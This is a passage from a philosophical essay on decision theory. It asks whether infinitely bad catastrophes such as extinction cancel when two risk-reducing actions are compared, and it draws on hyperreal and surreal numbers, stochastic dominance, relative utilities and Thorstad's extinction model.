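The utilities are unique only up to a linear transformation, meaning that we can multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant without changing the preferences they represent. Neither change affects the ratio of 1/2 between the benefits of A and B. The benefit of A is 0.01 times the utility gap between survival and extinction, and the benefit of B is 0.02 times the same gap. Adding a constant doesn't change the gap, and multiplying changes both benefits by the same factor.

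To show what infinite utilities add, Chen and Rubio imagine Theresa, who thinks there is a 60% chance that the true god is Odin and a 40% chance that it is Ra. Each god offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. Following Odin has an expected value 0.2ω higher, so no amount of money could persuade her to follow Ra. If salvation had a finite value and each extra dollar were worth the same to her, a large enough bribe would work. A government that regards extinction as infinitely bad would likewise refuse any payment to choose A over B.

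The surreal ω has an advantage over the hyperreal one. Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, notes that it is a specific number whose definition requires no ultrafilter. Harris imagines a man whose nap is equally likely to end at any minute, with no upper limit. There are ω minutes, each with probability 1/ω, and ω/2 of them are even. The probability that he wakes at an even minute is therefore (ω/2)/ω. The ω cancels, leaving 1/2, as we would expect.

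The disadvantage is that some facts about ordinary whole numbers don't carry over to their surreal counterparts. For example, no two positive ordinary whole numbers satisfy x² = 2y², but x = ω√2 and y = ω do, and both count as whole numbers in the surreal system. This doesn't affect the base case, which uses only the arithmetic of a field.

### Giving up the continuity axiom

The original continuity axiom is stricter than Chen and Rubio's. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* states a standard version. If someone prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r must be better than q and another must be worse, with both gambles using ordinary real probabilities between 0 and 1.

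Let p be losing nothing, q losing $1, and r extinction. The axiom then requires that some small enough chance of extinction be better than losing $1 for sure. If extinction is worth −ω, no chance is small enough. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance has an expected loss of ω divided by a trillion, which is still infinite.

Ord suggests either dropping the axiom or allowing infinitesimal probabilities. Chen and Rubio revise the axiom to allow them, so if losing $1 is a loss of one unit, it is exactly as bad as a 1/ω chance of extinction. This has a drawback, which Chen and Rubio acknowledge in their discussion of Theresa. If Odin were more likely than Ra by only a small enough infinitesimal, a finite bribe could persuade her to switch. Their theory can't describe someone who would refuse a bribe even then.

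Lehmann argues that violating the original axiom needn't be irrational. He describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery might give the patient a long and happy life or kill them immediately. Someone who would choose surgery at any positive chance of success violates continuity. Lehmann explains this preference by giving the long life an infinite utility.

Lehmann also proposes a different way to compare infinite values, on which x is larger than y only if (x − y)/x isn't infinitesimal. In the base case, the expected losses after A and B differ by one ninth of the larger one, so B is still better. But if the same action were available at two prices, the difference in cost would be infinitesimal next to 0.08ω, and the two versions would count as equally good. Under this rule, an infinite loss can therefore make finite costs irrelevant to the comparison while differences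 in probability still matter.

This rule weakens independence as well as continuity. In Lehmann's example, adding a free magazine as a consolation prize to a lottery for a holiday in Hawaii needn't make the lottery any better, even though the magazine is worth something. Applied to catastrophes, the rule could violate statewise dominance, as the extended reals do. Lehmann notes that its results can also change when we add the same constant to every option. If the universe already contained value of ω², the difference between A and B would be infinitesimal by comparison, and the two actions would tie.

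*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, a fuller account of Lehmann's theory, observes that other theories keep independence and reject only continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers, which we compare like words in a dictionary. The first entry decides, the second breaks ties, and so on. For catastrophes, the first entry could be the chance of extinction and the second the financial cost. B beats A on the first entry, so its higher cost doesn't matter.

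We can't divide one list by another, but we can convert the lists into numbers that we can divide. Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove a general result that covers these lists in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*. A collection of values fits inside a field containing the real numbers if we can add the values together, multiply them by real numbers and rank them completely, and if adding the same value to both sides never changes a ranking. The numbers in this field are series such as 3/ε + 5 + 2ε, where ε is an infinitesimal. The largest term determines the number's sign.

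A single shared severity still cancels without continuity. A coin toss between B and doing nothing leaves a 9% chance of catastrophe, the average of 8% and 10%. A also leaves a 9% chance, so the two are equally good. In any theory where the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, A must therefore lie exactly halfway between doing nothing and B, which makes its benefit half of B's, whatever the severity. This argument doesn't need some chance of extinction to be exactly as bad as losing $1, as continuity would require.

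The loss of continuity does affect comparisons between infinite and finite losses. Reducing the chance of extinction by any positive real amount becomes worth more than preventing any finite disaster. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical in this sense. He suspects that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand of us rather than in the values we assign to the options.

### Choosing an ultrafilter and a unit

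The value of a hyperreal sum can depend on the ultrafilter. Ord gives the example of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and −ω/2 if it contains the set of even positions.

Suppose these were the yearly losses from a catastrophe, with negative numbers as gains. The benefit of A divided by the benefit of B would be 1/2 whichever value we used for S. But if S were negative, the event would do good on balance, and B would be worse than A because it prevents more of the event. So in this example the ranking of A and B depends on the ultrafilter, even though the ratio doesn't.

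This problem can't arise if the running total of the loss from extinction tends to infinity, meaning that it eventually rises above any given finite level and stays there. Keisler proves that a sequence represents a positive infinite number under every ultrafilter exactly when its terms tend to infinity, so in this case B is better than A under every ultrafilter. A steady loss of one unit a year meets this condition, and so does a loss that varies but never falls below a tenth of a unit a year.

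Catastrophes of different severity are harder to compare. If their running totals keep overtaking each other, which one is worse can depend on the choice of ultrafilter. Ord considers leaving such cases undefined or picking one ultrafilter, but decides to accept only claims that are true under every ultrafilter. Picking one is unsatisfying because nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter. Its existence depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

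Keisler describes how Kanovei and Shelah got round part of this problem by combining the number systems from all the free ultrafilters on the whole numbers into one large, explicitly definable hyperreal system. But the combined system still contains many candidates for the value of a single running total, so it doesn't determine which severity to choose. If the catastrophes share one severity, we can avoid ultrafilters by using the surreal numbers or the series in Pedersen and Alexander.

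The choice of ω as a unit is also arbitrary. To cover every future year, a sum must run to some infinite number, but it could stop at ω/2 as easily as at ω, since there is no smallest infinite hyperreal number. Stopping at ω/2 would halve the severity of a loss of one unit a year, but it would also halve the benefits of A and B, so their ratio would stay the same. Ord compares ω to the platinum rod that once defined the metre, since any other rod would have served as well. An arbitrary unit is fine if we use it consistently, but we can't compare two catastrophes measured in unrelated units.

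Alexander Pruss argues that nothing makes it rational to choose one infinitesimal over another as the probability of an event. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) examines this criticism, and its sequel, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), replies that the choice is much less open if the probabilities must obey the transfer principle's rules as a whole. The base case avoids this dispute because its probabilities are ordinary real numbers. A similar criticism applies to severity, since there may be no reason to call extinction ω rather than 5ω, but that choice cancels in the comparison.

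When losses are spread across infinite space, the total depends on where we start counting and on the shape of the region we expand. If the density of value is the same everywhere, an expanding cube gives a total of 8ω³ times that density, while an expanding sphere gives about 4.2ω³ times. Ord can remove this difference by dividing by the volume of the starting shape, but there is no physically natural starting point. This makes it hard to say how severe the loss is, though it doesn't change the ratio between two actions that prevent the same loss.

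The theory can also give unequal losses the same total. Yearly losses of 1, 3, 5 and so on add up to ω². An infinite loss of ω every year, multiplied by the number of years, also comes to ω², although it is worse in every year. Ord leaves this conflict unresolved. An analyst who relied on the totals would cancel two severities that differ.

### Infinite losses without parts

Ord assigns values to losses by adding up finite parts, so his method doesn't assign a value to an indivisible infinite loss. Schell's view of extinction seems to involve a loss of this kind. The hyperreal numbers include many possible values for it, but Ord gives no rule for choosing among them.

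In the base case, both actions address the same catastrophe, so any positive value we pick for S appears in both benefits and cancels. We don't need a rule for picking that value, only the assumption that the loss has some value in a field.

A critic could say that this assumption begs the question, because S/S = 1 is one of the laws of a field. Someone who believes that extinction is the worst possible outcome, and that even a small chance of it is as bad as certainty, won't accept that its severity belongs to a field. But they must then also accept that B is no better than doing nothing. Anyone who thinks B is better, and who values a gamble at the average of its possible results, has to place A halfway between B and doing nothing. They can get the ratio of 1/2 from these two beliefs without first choosing a number for extinction.

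The missing rule matters more when the actions address different catastrophes. Suppose A lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, B lowers the chance of a permanent global tyranny by two, and someone regards both catastrophes as indivisible infinite losses. The ratio of A's benefit to B's is then half the ratio of extinction's severity to tyranny's, and Ord's theory gives no way to determine the ratio of severities. Barrett's method of counting every event above a threshold as an equal loss doesn't help, because ω and ω² both exceed every finite threshold, yet ω² is infinitely larger than ω.

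The shortcut can work well even if two catastrophes aren't exactly equally bad. If one would cause extinction next year and the other in 10,000 years, their severities might be ω and ω − 10,000. Their ratio is infinitesimally close to 1, so treating them as equal would make no practical difference to the relative value of preventing them. But this conclusion relies on knowing that the losses differ by a finite amount, and for two indivisible losses we would need a separate argument to show that they do.

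## Ranking actions without dividing by the severity

If A and B cost the same, a government choosing between them only needs to know that B is better, not that A is worth half as much. If we can show that B is better without putting a number on S, the choice doesn't depend on whether ∞/∞ equals 1.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing that well or better, and a higher chance for at least one level. The base case has only two levels, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Nothing is worse than the catastrophe, so every option is certain to do at least that well. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 90% if nobody acts, 91% after action A and 92% after action B. B therefore dominates A, and A dominates doing nothing.

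The only assumption about severity is that the catastrophe is worse than no catastrophe. The ranking would be the same whether the loss were 100,000 lives, ω or an indivisible infinity like Schell's. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* compares the principle that we should never choose a stochastically dominated option to a "Moorean fact", something more certain than any philosophical argument against it.

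Statewise dominance is harder to achieve, because the better option has to do at least as well in every possible state. In the earlier table of random draws, B prevented the catastrophe whenever A did. Real actions often work against different threats. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, A deflects asteroids and B stops pandemics:

| Number drawn | Do nothing | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (other causes) | extinction | extinction | extinction |
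| 8 or 9 (pandemic) | extinction | extinction | safe |
| 10 (asteroid) | extinction | safe | extinction |
| 11 to 100 | safe | safe | safe |

B does better if the number is 8 or 9, and A does better if it is 10, so neither statewise dominates the other. But the chance of extinction is 8% under B and 9% under A, so B stochastically dominates A.

We can get from one kind of dominance to the other with a principle that Meacham calls Stochastic Equivalence. Under this principle, two options are equally good if they give the same chances of the same outcomes, no matter which states bring those outcomes about. B is then exactly as good as an action that prevents extinction at 9 and 10 instead of 8 and 9. That action statewise dominates A, so B must be better than A too. To reject this argument, someone would have to care whether an asteroid or a pandemic causes extinction, even when the result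 is equally bad.

The same reasoning applies to St Petersburg losses. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, compares a St Petersburg gamble whose payoffs start at 1 unit with another that doubles every payoff. If we turn the payoffs into losses and the same coin tosses settle both gambles, the doubled one is worse in every state. If each gamble has its own coin, the original can turn out worse, so statewise dominance no longer applies. But for any given amount, the doubled gamble is at least as likely to lose that much or more. For example, its chance of losing at least 8 units is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for the original. The doubled gamble is therefore worse by stochastic dominance, although both have an expected loss of ∞ in the extended reals.

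Some philosophers reject these principles. In 2009, Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that Stochastic Equivalence contradicts some other plausible assumptions. Meacham discusses the proof and argues that the principle survives. The dispute grew out of attempts to extend decision theory to gambles without finite expected values, such as the St Petersburg game. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe's damage has no finite expected value therefore has some reason to worry about the dispute.

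When the actions address different catastrophes, we also need to know which catastrophe is worse. Suppose extinction and a permanent global tyranny each have a 10% chance of happening and can't both happen. A lowers the chance of extinction to 9%, and B lowers the chance of tyranny to 8%:

| Action | Extinction | Tyranny | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| B | 10% | 8% | 82% |

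If extinction and tyranny are equally bad, B dominates because it leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, compared with 19% for A. B also dominates if tyranny is worse, because it leaves a lower chance of tyranny as well. If extinction is worse, neither dominates, because A leaves a lower chance of extinction but B leaves a lower overall chance of catastrophe.

The assumption of equality concerns only how two outcomes rank, not their chances, so it doesn't presuppose that B is better. It also can't yield the ratio of 1/2, because B would dominate A just as clearly if B removed the whole risk.

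### Schlesinger's rule

Schlesinger's tie-breaker for Pascal's Wager gives the same ranking. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) states that if two acts offer different chances of the same prize, or of equally valuable ones, we should prefer the act with the higher chance. Decision theorists already accept this rule for finite prizes, and in 1994 Schlesinger proposed extending it to infinite ones. Bartha finds the rule plausible but agrees with earlier critics that it looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a general theory of preferences.

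In an appendix, Bartha shows that the rule follows from more basic axioms. One says that we can rank all gambles consistently. Another says that replacing a prize with a better one, while keeping its probability the same, improves a gamble. A third says that when one gamble leads to another, only the final probabilities matter. In the base case, the argument goes as follows:

1. B gives a 92% chance of safety.
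2. Replace safety, as the prize, with a second gamble that gives safety 91 times out of 92 and the catastrophe otherwise. This is a worse prize than certain safety, so the change makes B worse.
3. The altered version of B gives safety with a probability of 0.92 × 91/92 = 0.91, which is the chance that A gives.
4. A is therefore worse than B.

No step uses the size of the loss. Someone who thinks A and B tie has to reject one of the axioms. The arithmetic of ∞ conflicts with the axiom about better prizes, which is why Chen and Rubio's three coin-toss bets tied despite their different payoffs on tails.

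Hájek and Jackson raise a different difficulty, which is that a person may not be able to choose to wager for God, only to try to. Similarly, a government may only be able to attempt B. If the attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding and otherwise achieves nothing, it leaves a 9.2% chance of catastrophe. If A is certain to work, it leaves a 9% chance and is the better choice. The rule still applies, but we have to apply it to what the government can decide to do.

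Bartha states the rule only for equal prizes. Schlesinger's own wording, which Bartha quotes in a note, omits this restriction: when the expected values are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". Taken literally, this would favour lowering the chance of losing one unit a year forever by two percentage points over lowering the chance of losing a million units a year forever by one percentage point. The restriction is needed to avoid this result, but the rule gives no way to establish that two infinite losses are equal.

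### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha provides the general theory that he finds missing in Schlesinger. Instead of giving each outcome a value of its own, he compares outcomes in pairs, measured from a baseline. With finite utilities, the relative utility of X to Y from the baseline Z is:

U(X, Y; Z) = (u(X) − u(Z)) / (u(Y) − u(Z))

If Z is worth 0, X is worth 25 and Y is worth 100, the ratio is 1/4. Someone with these utilities would be indifferent between getting X for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of Y and a 75% chance of Z. When Y is better than X, Bartha defines the relative utility of X to Y as the probability of Y that makes the gamble as good as X. We can find this probability by asking about preferences, without first knowing any utilities.

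This definition also covers infinite value. If someone prefers any chance of Y, however small, to having X for certain, the relative utility of X to Y is 0, and that of Y to X is ∞. For example, a believer might prefer any chance of salvation to any amount of money. The relative utility of salvation to itself is still 1, because only a 100% chance of salvation is as good as salvation. Bartha gets this 1 from the believer's preferences, without dividing ∞ by ∞.

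Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His proof assumes all the axioms behind Schlesinger's rule except continuity. Relative to salvation, every worldly outcome has utility 0. If God exists with probability q, wagering for God is therefore worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth q/2, which breaks the tie Hájek found between the two.

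The baseline can't be better than any of the outcomes we compare, so Bartha uses the infinite loss itself as the baseline when there is one. In the base case, we can also measure from doing nothing:

| Comparison | Baseline | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| A to no catastrophe | catastrophe | 0.91 |
| B to no catastrophe | catastrophe | 0.92 |
| A to B | catastrophe | 91/92 |
| A to B | doing nothing | 1/2 |
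| A to saving 1,000 lives | doing nothing | ∞ |
| B to saving 1,000 lives | doing nothing | ∞ |

Measured from the catastrophe, A is almost as good as B, because the ratio compares the total chances of safety. To compare the benefits of acting, we must measure from doing nothing. As before, A is exactly as good as an even chance of B or doing nothing, so the ratio is 1/2. The last two rows assume that the catastrophe is infinitely bad, and show how both benefits can be infinite compared with a finite good while A's is half of B's.

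This lets Bartha answer Hájek's dilemma about absorption. Because salvation has no number, there is no larger number, such as ω + 1, that could stand for something better. Someone who believes that extinction is the worst possible outcome can use the same approach, with extinction as the baseline. Nothing ranks below it, and a smaller chance of it is still better.

### When are two infinite losses equal?

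Relative utilities also give equality a meaning that we can test. Bartha imagines Alex, who is being robbed and can flee or cooperate. The result depends on whether the robber is nasty and whether he is fit:

| Robber | If Alex flees | If Alex cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Nasty and fit | brutal murder | gentle murder |
| Nasty and flabby | escape | gentle murder |
| Not nasty, fit | injury | no injury |
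| Not nasty, flabby | escape | no injury |

Alex regards any murder as infinitely bad, so both choices have an expected value of −∞. Bartha takes brutal murder as the baseline, assigning 0 to both murders and 1 to every outcome that Alex survives. If the four cases are equally likely, fleeing is worth 0.75 and cooperating is worth 0.5.

Giving both murders a value of 0 is a strong assumption. By Bartha's definition, it means Alex must prefer a one-in-a-million chance of escape, with a brutal murder otherwise, to a gentle murder for certain. The same applies to two kinds of extinction, one painless and the other following decades of torture. Someone who counts them as equal must prefer a one-in-a-million chance of no catastrophe, with the torture and extinction otherwise, to painless extinction for certain. People who consider extinction infinitely bad and the torture only finitely bad should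 accept this, but many others would not.

The method can also compare indivisible losses, for which Ord's theory had no rule. Suppose someone is indifferent between tyranny for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of no catastrophe and a 40% chance of extinction. For this person, tyranny is 40% as bad as extinction. If action A lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and action B lowers the chance of tyranny by two, the ratio of A's benefit to B's is 0.01 to 0.008 (0.02 × 0.4), so A is better. If the two catastrophes were equally bad, A would be worth half as much as B.

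Bartha also proposes an optional shortcut, the Parallax Postulate. If an outcome is already infinitely good relative to the baseline, any better outcome counts as equal to it. He compares this to distant stars, which appear fixed from Earth even though some are much farther away. If one god, Argle, offers an endless life of finite happiness and another, Bargle, offers an endless life in which every moment is infinitely happy, then under the postulate we should follow whichever god is more likely to exist. Without it, someone might prefer any chance of Bargle's reward to the certainty of Argle's, and would follow Bargle however unlikely he was.

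The postulate stipulates that infinite rewards are equal, as Barrett's threshold does for catastrophes, so only probabilities are left to compare. Used this way, it assumes the cancellation claim and so can't support it. Bartha presents the postulate as prudent advice that people may reject. His definitions also allow one infinite reward to be worth a finite multiple of another. For example, someone who would accept a 50% chance of Bargle's reward in place of a certain reward from Argle values Bargle's reward at twice Argle's.

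The rest of the theory also depends on preferences that people already have. Bartha says that calling salvation infinitely good presupposes a preference for any chance of salvation over any finite prize. He aims to show that such preferences are consistent, not to persuade anyone to adopt them. Similarly, a preference for B over A comes from his starting axioms. Someone indifferent between the two actions doesn't have to accept those axioms, but must then explain why a better prize at the same odds doesn't improve a gamble.

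Oppy objects in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* that the theory rules out infinitesimal probabilities, although they are no more suspect than infinite utilities. Bartha does assume that all probabilities are real numbers. This assumption excludes some versions of the Wager but not the base case, whose probabilities are 10%, 9% and 8%.

### Lexical ranking

The lists of numbers in Hausner's theorem produce a lexical ranking, which compares actions first by their chance of the infinite loss and then by their finite costs. In the base case, we score extinction as 1 and every other outcome as 0, and an action's first score is the probability-weighted average. Its second score is its cost in billions of dollars. Doing nothing scores (0.10, 0), A scores (0.09, 1) and B scores (0.08, 3). B ranks highest because it has the lowest first score.

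Bartha describes a version that Hájek had discussed for Pascal's Wager. It has one score for earthly goods and a dominant one for salvation. Wagering for God then beats tossing a coin because it gives a higher average score for salvation.

Lexical ranking can also recover the ratio between A and B. A lowers the first score by 0.01 and B lowers it by 0.02, so A achieves half as much on the score that decides the ranking. This division involves only finite numbers because we left out the severity, S, when we gave extinction a score of 1, not because S canceled.

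With two catastrophes, which action is better depends on the scores. If extinction and tyranny both score 1, B is better, because it lowers the average score by 0.02 and A lowers it by 0.01. Someone who thinks tyranny is 40% as bad as extinction would score tyranny at 0.4, and A would be better. If tyranny is infinitely less bad than extinction but still infinitely worse than any finite loss, it needs a separate score between extinction's and that of any finite loss. A would then be better even if B removed the entire risk of tyranny.

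Giving both catastrophes the same score therefore assumes that their severities have a ratio of 1, and we can't tell from the form of the ranking whether that is true. Bartha prefers relative utilities partly because adding a new level to a lexical ranking means rewriting the scores of every outcome. With relative utilities, we can often add a comparison and leave the existing ones unchanged.

### Colyvan's relative expectation theory

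In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing options by the differences between their outcomes. For each state, we subtract the second option's value from the first's and multiply the difference by the state's probability. If the results add up to a positive total, the first option is better.

Colyvan's example is the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game in every state. Both have an expected value of ∞, so standard decision theory ranks them equally. But the expected difference between their payoffs is 1, so the Petrograd game is better. If one catastrophe caused St Petersburg losses and another caused one unit more in every state, we could show in the same way that the second was worse.

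The method fails when both options lead to an infinite loss in the same state. Suppose that extinction is worth −∞, safety is worth 0, and B prevents extinction whenever A does:

| Number drawn | Value after B | Value after A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | −∞ | −∞ | undefined |
| 9 | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| 10 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One undefined difference makes the total undefined, so the theory doesn't even imply that B is as good as itself. Meacham restricts the theory to outcomes of finite value, so this isn't a mistake in it, but we can't use it on an infinite severity of this kind.

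If the two options lead to extinction in different states, some differences are ∞ and others are −∞, so their sum is still undefined. The theory can rank two options only if at least one of them carries no chance of extinction, and the extended reals can already rank those pairs.

One repair is to count the difference between an outcome and itself as zero, whatever the outcome is worth. This assumes that S − S = 0 when S is infinite, which is the version of cancellation needed for subtraction. The first row of the table then contributes nothing, and B is better than A by 0.01 × ∞, which is ∞. But the benefits of A and B are both still infinite, so their ratio is still ∞/∞. For two different catastrophes that are equally bad, we would also have to assume that the difference between their severities is zero.

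Meacham points out two further limits. First, the probability of each state must be the same whichever option we choose. A and B change the probabilities of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", so we can't use those as the states in the base case and need something like the draw from 1 to 100. Second, the repaired theory still can't rank two options when one is infinitely better in some states and infinitely worse in others. For example, when A stops asteroids and B stops pandemics, B gains ∞ relative to A at draws 8 and 9 and loses ∞ at draw 10.

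Meacham solves both problems by matching outcomes by rank. We order each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compare the worst 1% of one with the worst 1% of the other, then the next 1%, and so on. B differs from A only in the ninth 1%, where A leads to extinction and B doesn't. With S − S = 0, B is better. If one option stochastically dominates another, no matched difference favours the dominated option, so ∞ and −∞ never appear in the same sum. But Colyvan and Hájek's *Making Ado Without Expectations* concludes that neither relative expectation theory nor Bartha's relative utilities solves all the problems that arise when expected values are missing.

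Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes a case in which even matching outcomes by rank doesn't show which action is better. Extinction has a value of 0, while survival could lead to a finite future of almost any value, good or bad. Enormously good and enormously bad futures are both likely enough to contribute infinite amounts to the expected value of survival, one positive and one negative, so it is undefined. When an action raises the chance of survival, the positive differences between matched outcomes also add up to ∞, and the negative ones to −∞. Stochastic dominance can't rank the action either, because the action makes both the best and the worst futures more likely.

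Wilkinson proposes cutting off an equal share of the best and worst outcomes, comparing what remains, and letting the share shrink towards zero. Under this method, preventing extinction has no net value if good and bad futures are equally likely, and is better than doing nothing if good futures are more likely. However, the method violates independence, and the axiom about better prizes that supports Schlesinger's rule is a form of independence.

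## Infinite severity as the limit of ever larger finite losses

Wilkinson's method compares two actions while every quantity is still finite, and only then shrinks the cut-off. We can treat infinite severity the same way. On this view, the loss from an infinitely bad catastrophe rises above every finite level as we count more of it, for example by looking further into the future. We don't assign it a size of ∞ or ω. Let S(N) be the loss counted up to stage N. We compare the actions at each N, and then see what the comparison tends to as N grows.

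### Comparing first and taking the limit afterwards

In the base case, the benefit of A is 0.01S(N) and that of B is 0.02S(N). Their ratio is 1/2 at every stage, so its limit is also 1/2. If we take the limits before dividing, both benefits become ∞ and the ratio becomes ∞/∞.

We can also use the limit to account for costs. If B costs $2 billion more than A, it is worth the extra money when 0.01S(N) exceeds $2 billion, or equivalently when S(N) exceeds $200 billion. A higher price would raise this threshold, but B would still be the better choice at every severity above it.

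The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss objected to treating an infinite magnitude as something completed. He wrote that infinity is "merely a figure of speech, the true meaning being a limit". The physicist E. T. Jaynes opens his textbook chapter *Paradoxes of probability theory* (2012) with this remark. The blog post *Trust in Bayes* applies the idea to decision theory, and attributes most paradoxes there to assuming an infinity without obtaining it as the limit of a finite calculation.

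John Q (2004), in *Paradoxes and infinity*, proposes a general test: a problem is posed incorrectly if a result holds for every finite n but is strictly reversed in the infinite case. Leben's AI wager fails this test, because an infinite severity reverses the recommendation that every large finite severity gives. Hájek's tie is less clearly a failure, because the preference for B disappears at infinity without reversing. John Q bases the test on the premise that we are finite creatures in a finite universe, which someone who thinks humanity could last forever may not accept.

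A critic can also object that what is true of every finite stage may be false of the whole. Each S(N) is finite but the complete loss isn't, so the ratio might not carry over either. One answer is that there is no complete loss, and "infinite severity" only describes how S(N) behaves. Someone who believes in a complete loss must instead assume that comparisons between infinite losses agree with the limit of the comparisons between their finite stages. Neither answer works for Schell's indivisible loss, which has no stages. We could represent it by a growing sequence, and any such sequence would give 1/2, but we would be stipulating that the loss behaves like a growing finite one.

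### Losses that grow at different speeds

Now suppose A lowers the chance of one catastrophe by one percentage point and B lowers the chance of another by two. If the losses are S₁(N) and S₂(N), the ratio of A's benefit to B's is half of S₁(N)/S₂(N). Both losses grow without bound in every row below:

| S₁(N) | S₂(N) | A divided by B as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| N | N² | tends to 0 |
| N + 10,000 | N | tends to 1/2 |
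| 3N | N | stays at 3/2 |
| N² | N | grows without bound |
| largest power of 10 up to N | N | keeps moving between about 1/20 and 1/2 |

We therefore cannot infer the ratio of two losses from the fact that both are infinite. The cancellation claim holds in the limit if S₁(N)/S₂(N) tends to 1, even if the losses are never equal. In the last row, the ratio of benefits stays within narrow bounds but has no limit. B is still better at every stage because the ratio never exceeds 1/2.

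These comparisons need a common N. If we counted one steady loss over N years and an identical one over N centuries, the second would seem a hundred times as bad. *Trust in Bayes* makes the same point about the ratio of two numbers M and N, which depends on how each approaches infinity.

Economists use a similar method, the overtaking criterion, to rank endless streams of benefits. A stream x is better than a stream y if there is some time T after which the running total of x always stays above that of y:

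x₁ + … + xₜ > y₁ + … + yₜ for every t > T

For losses, the better option is the one whose running total eventually stays lower. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 billion a year forever, option A costs $1 billion and option B costs $3 billion. The expected total up to year t, in billions, is 1 + 0.09t for A and 3 + 0.08t for B. B is better because its total is lower in every year after year 200.

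The criterion ranks options without giving a ratio, and it sometimes fails to rank catastrophes whose total losses have a limiting ratio. Suppose one catastrophe causes a loss of 1 unit every year and another causes losses of 2, 0, 0 and 2 units in a repeating four-year pattern. Their running totals begin 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 2, 4. Neither total stays ahead, so the criterion doesn't rank either catastrophe as worse. But the ratio of the totals tends to 1, so in the limit, lowering the chance of either catastrophe by two percentage points is worth twice as much as lowering the chance of the other by one.

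*Evaluating the Infinite* shows that the overtaking criterion gives the same ranking as hyperreal sums, provided we accept only the hyperreal verdicts that hold under every ultrafilter. Ord therefore recommends the criterion to anyone who only wants to rank streams, and hyperreal numbers to anyone who also needs differences, ratios or comparisons under uncertainty. The criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Ord cites proofs that any ranking that fills these gaps must rely on the axiom of choice if it also counts a stream as better when any period improves, and as equally good when finitely many periods are reordered.

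### Thorstad's Simple Model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, analyses a model of extinction by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which severity is finite but can be as large as we like. In this Simple Model, every century of human existence is worth v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the world is:

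v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The world is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

If we went extinct this century, we would lose the present century as well as the later ones. The severity of extinction is therefore v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. This is finite for every r above zero and grows without bound as r falls towards zero.

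An action that lowers this century's risk by a fixed amount D, without changing later risks, is worth D × v/r. The ratio of two such actions' benefits always equals the ratio of their reductions. If r is 10%, the severity is 10v, so A is worth 0.1v and B is worth 0.2v.

An action might instead remove a fraction f of this century's risk. The reduction is then fr, and its value is fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r:

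| Risk per century | Severity of extinction | Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Removing 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.0005v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.005v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.05v | 0.1v |
| 0.02% | 5,000v | 0.5v | 0.1v |

As the risk falls, extinction becomes more severe, but there is less risk left to remove. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly v, however small r is. Thorstad concludes that reducing extinction risk may be less valuable than many people suppose. If an action lowers this century's risk by a trillionth of its original level, it is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

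An analyst therefore has to say what stays fixed as the severity grows. The relative value of two fixed reductions in risk stays the same, as does that of two fractional reductions, but the relative value of a fixed and a fractional reduction depends on the risk r. Suppose A lowers the risk by one percentage point and B removes a fifth of it. When r is 10%, B lowers the risk by two points, so A is worth half as much as B. When r is 2%, B lowers it by only 0.4 points, so A is worth two and a half times as much as B. The kind of reduction also matters when we compare either action with a finite good, because the value of a fractional reduction stays at fv as the severity grows, while the value of a fixed reduction rises.

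However, a fixed reduction of one percentage point is impossible once r is below 1%. To keep the 10% chance in the base case while the severity grows, we must let the present risk differ from later risks. Thorstad considers this possibility as the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one, extinction this century would lose 10,000v. A is then worth 100v and B 200v. As the later risk approaches zero, both benefits grow without bound and their ratio stays at 1/2.

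The length of the dangerous period changes the benefits of A and B but not their ratio. If the 10% risk lasted for 20 centuries before falling to 0.01%, humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. The severity of extinction this century would then be only about 1,360v, so A would be worth 13.6v and B 27.2v. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false. If he is right, it can't be used to show that the severity is enormous, but B is still worth twice as much as A.

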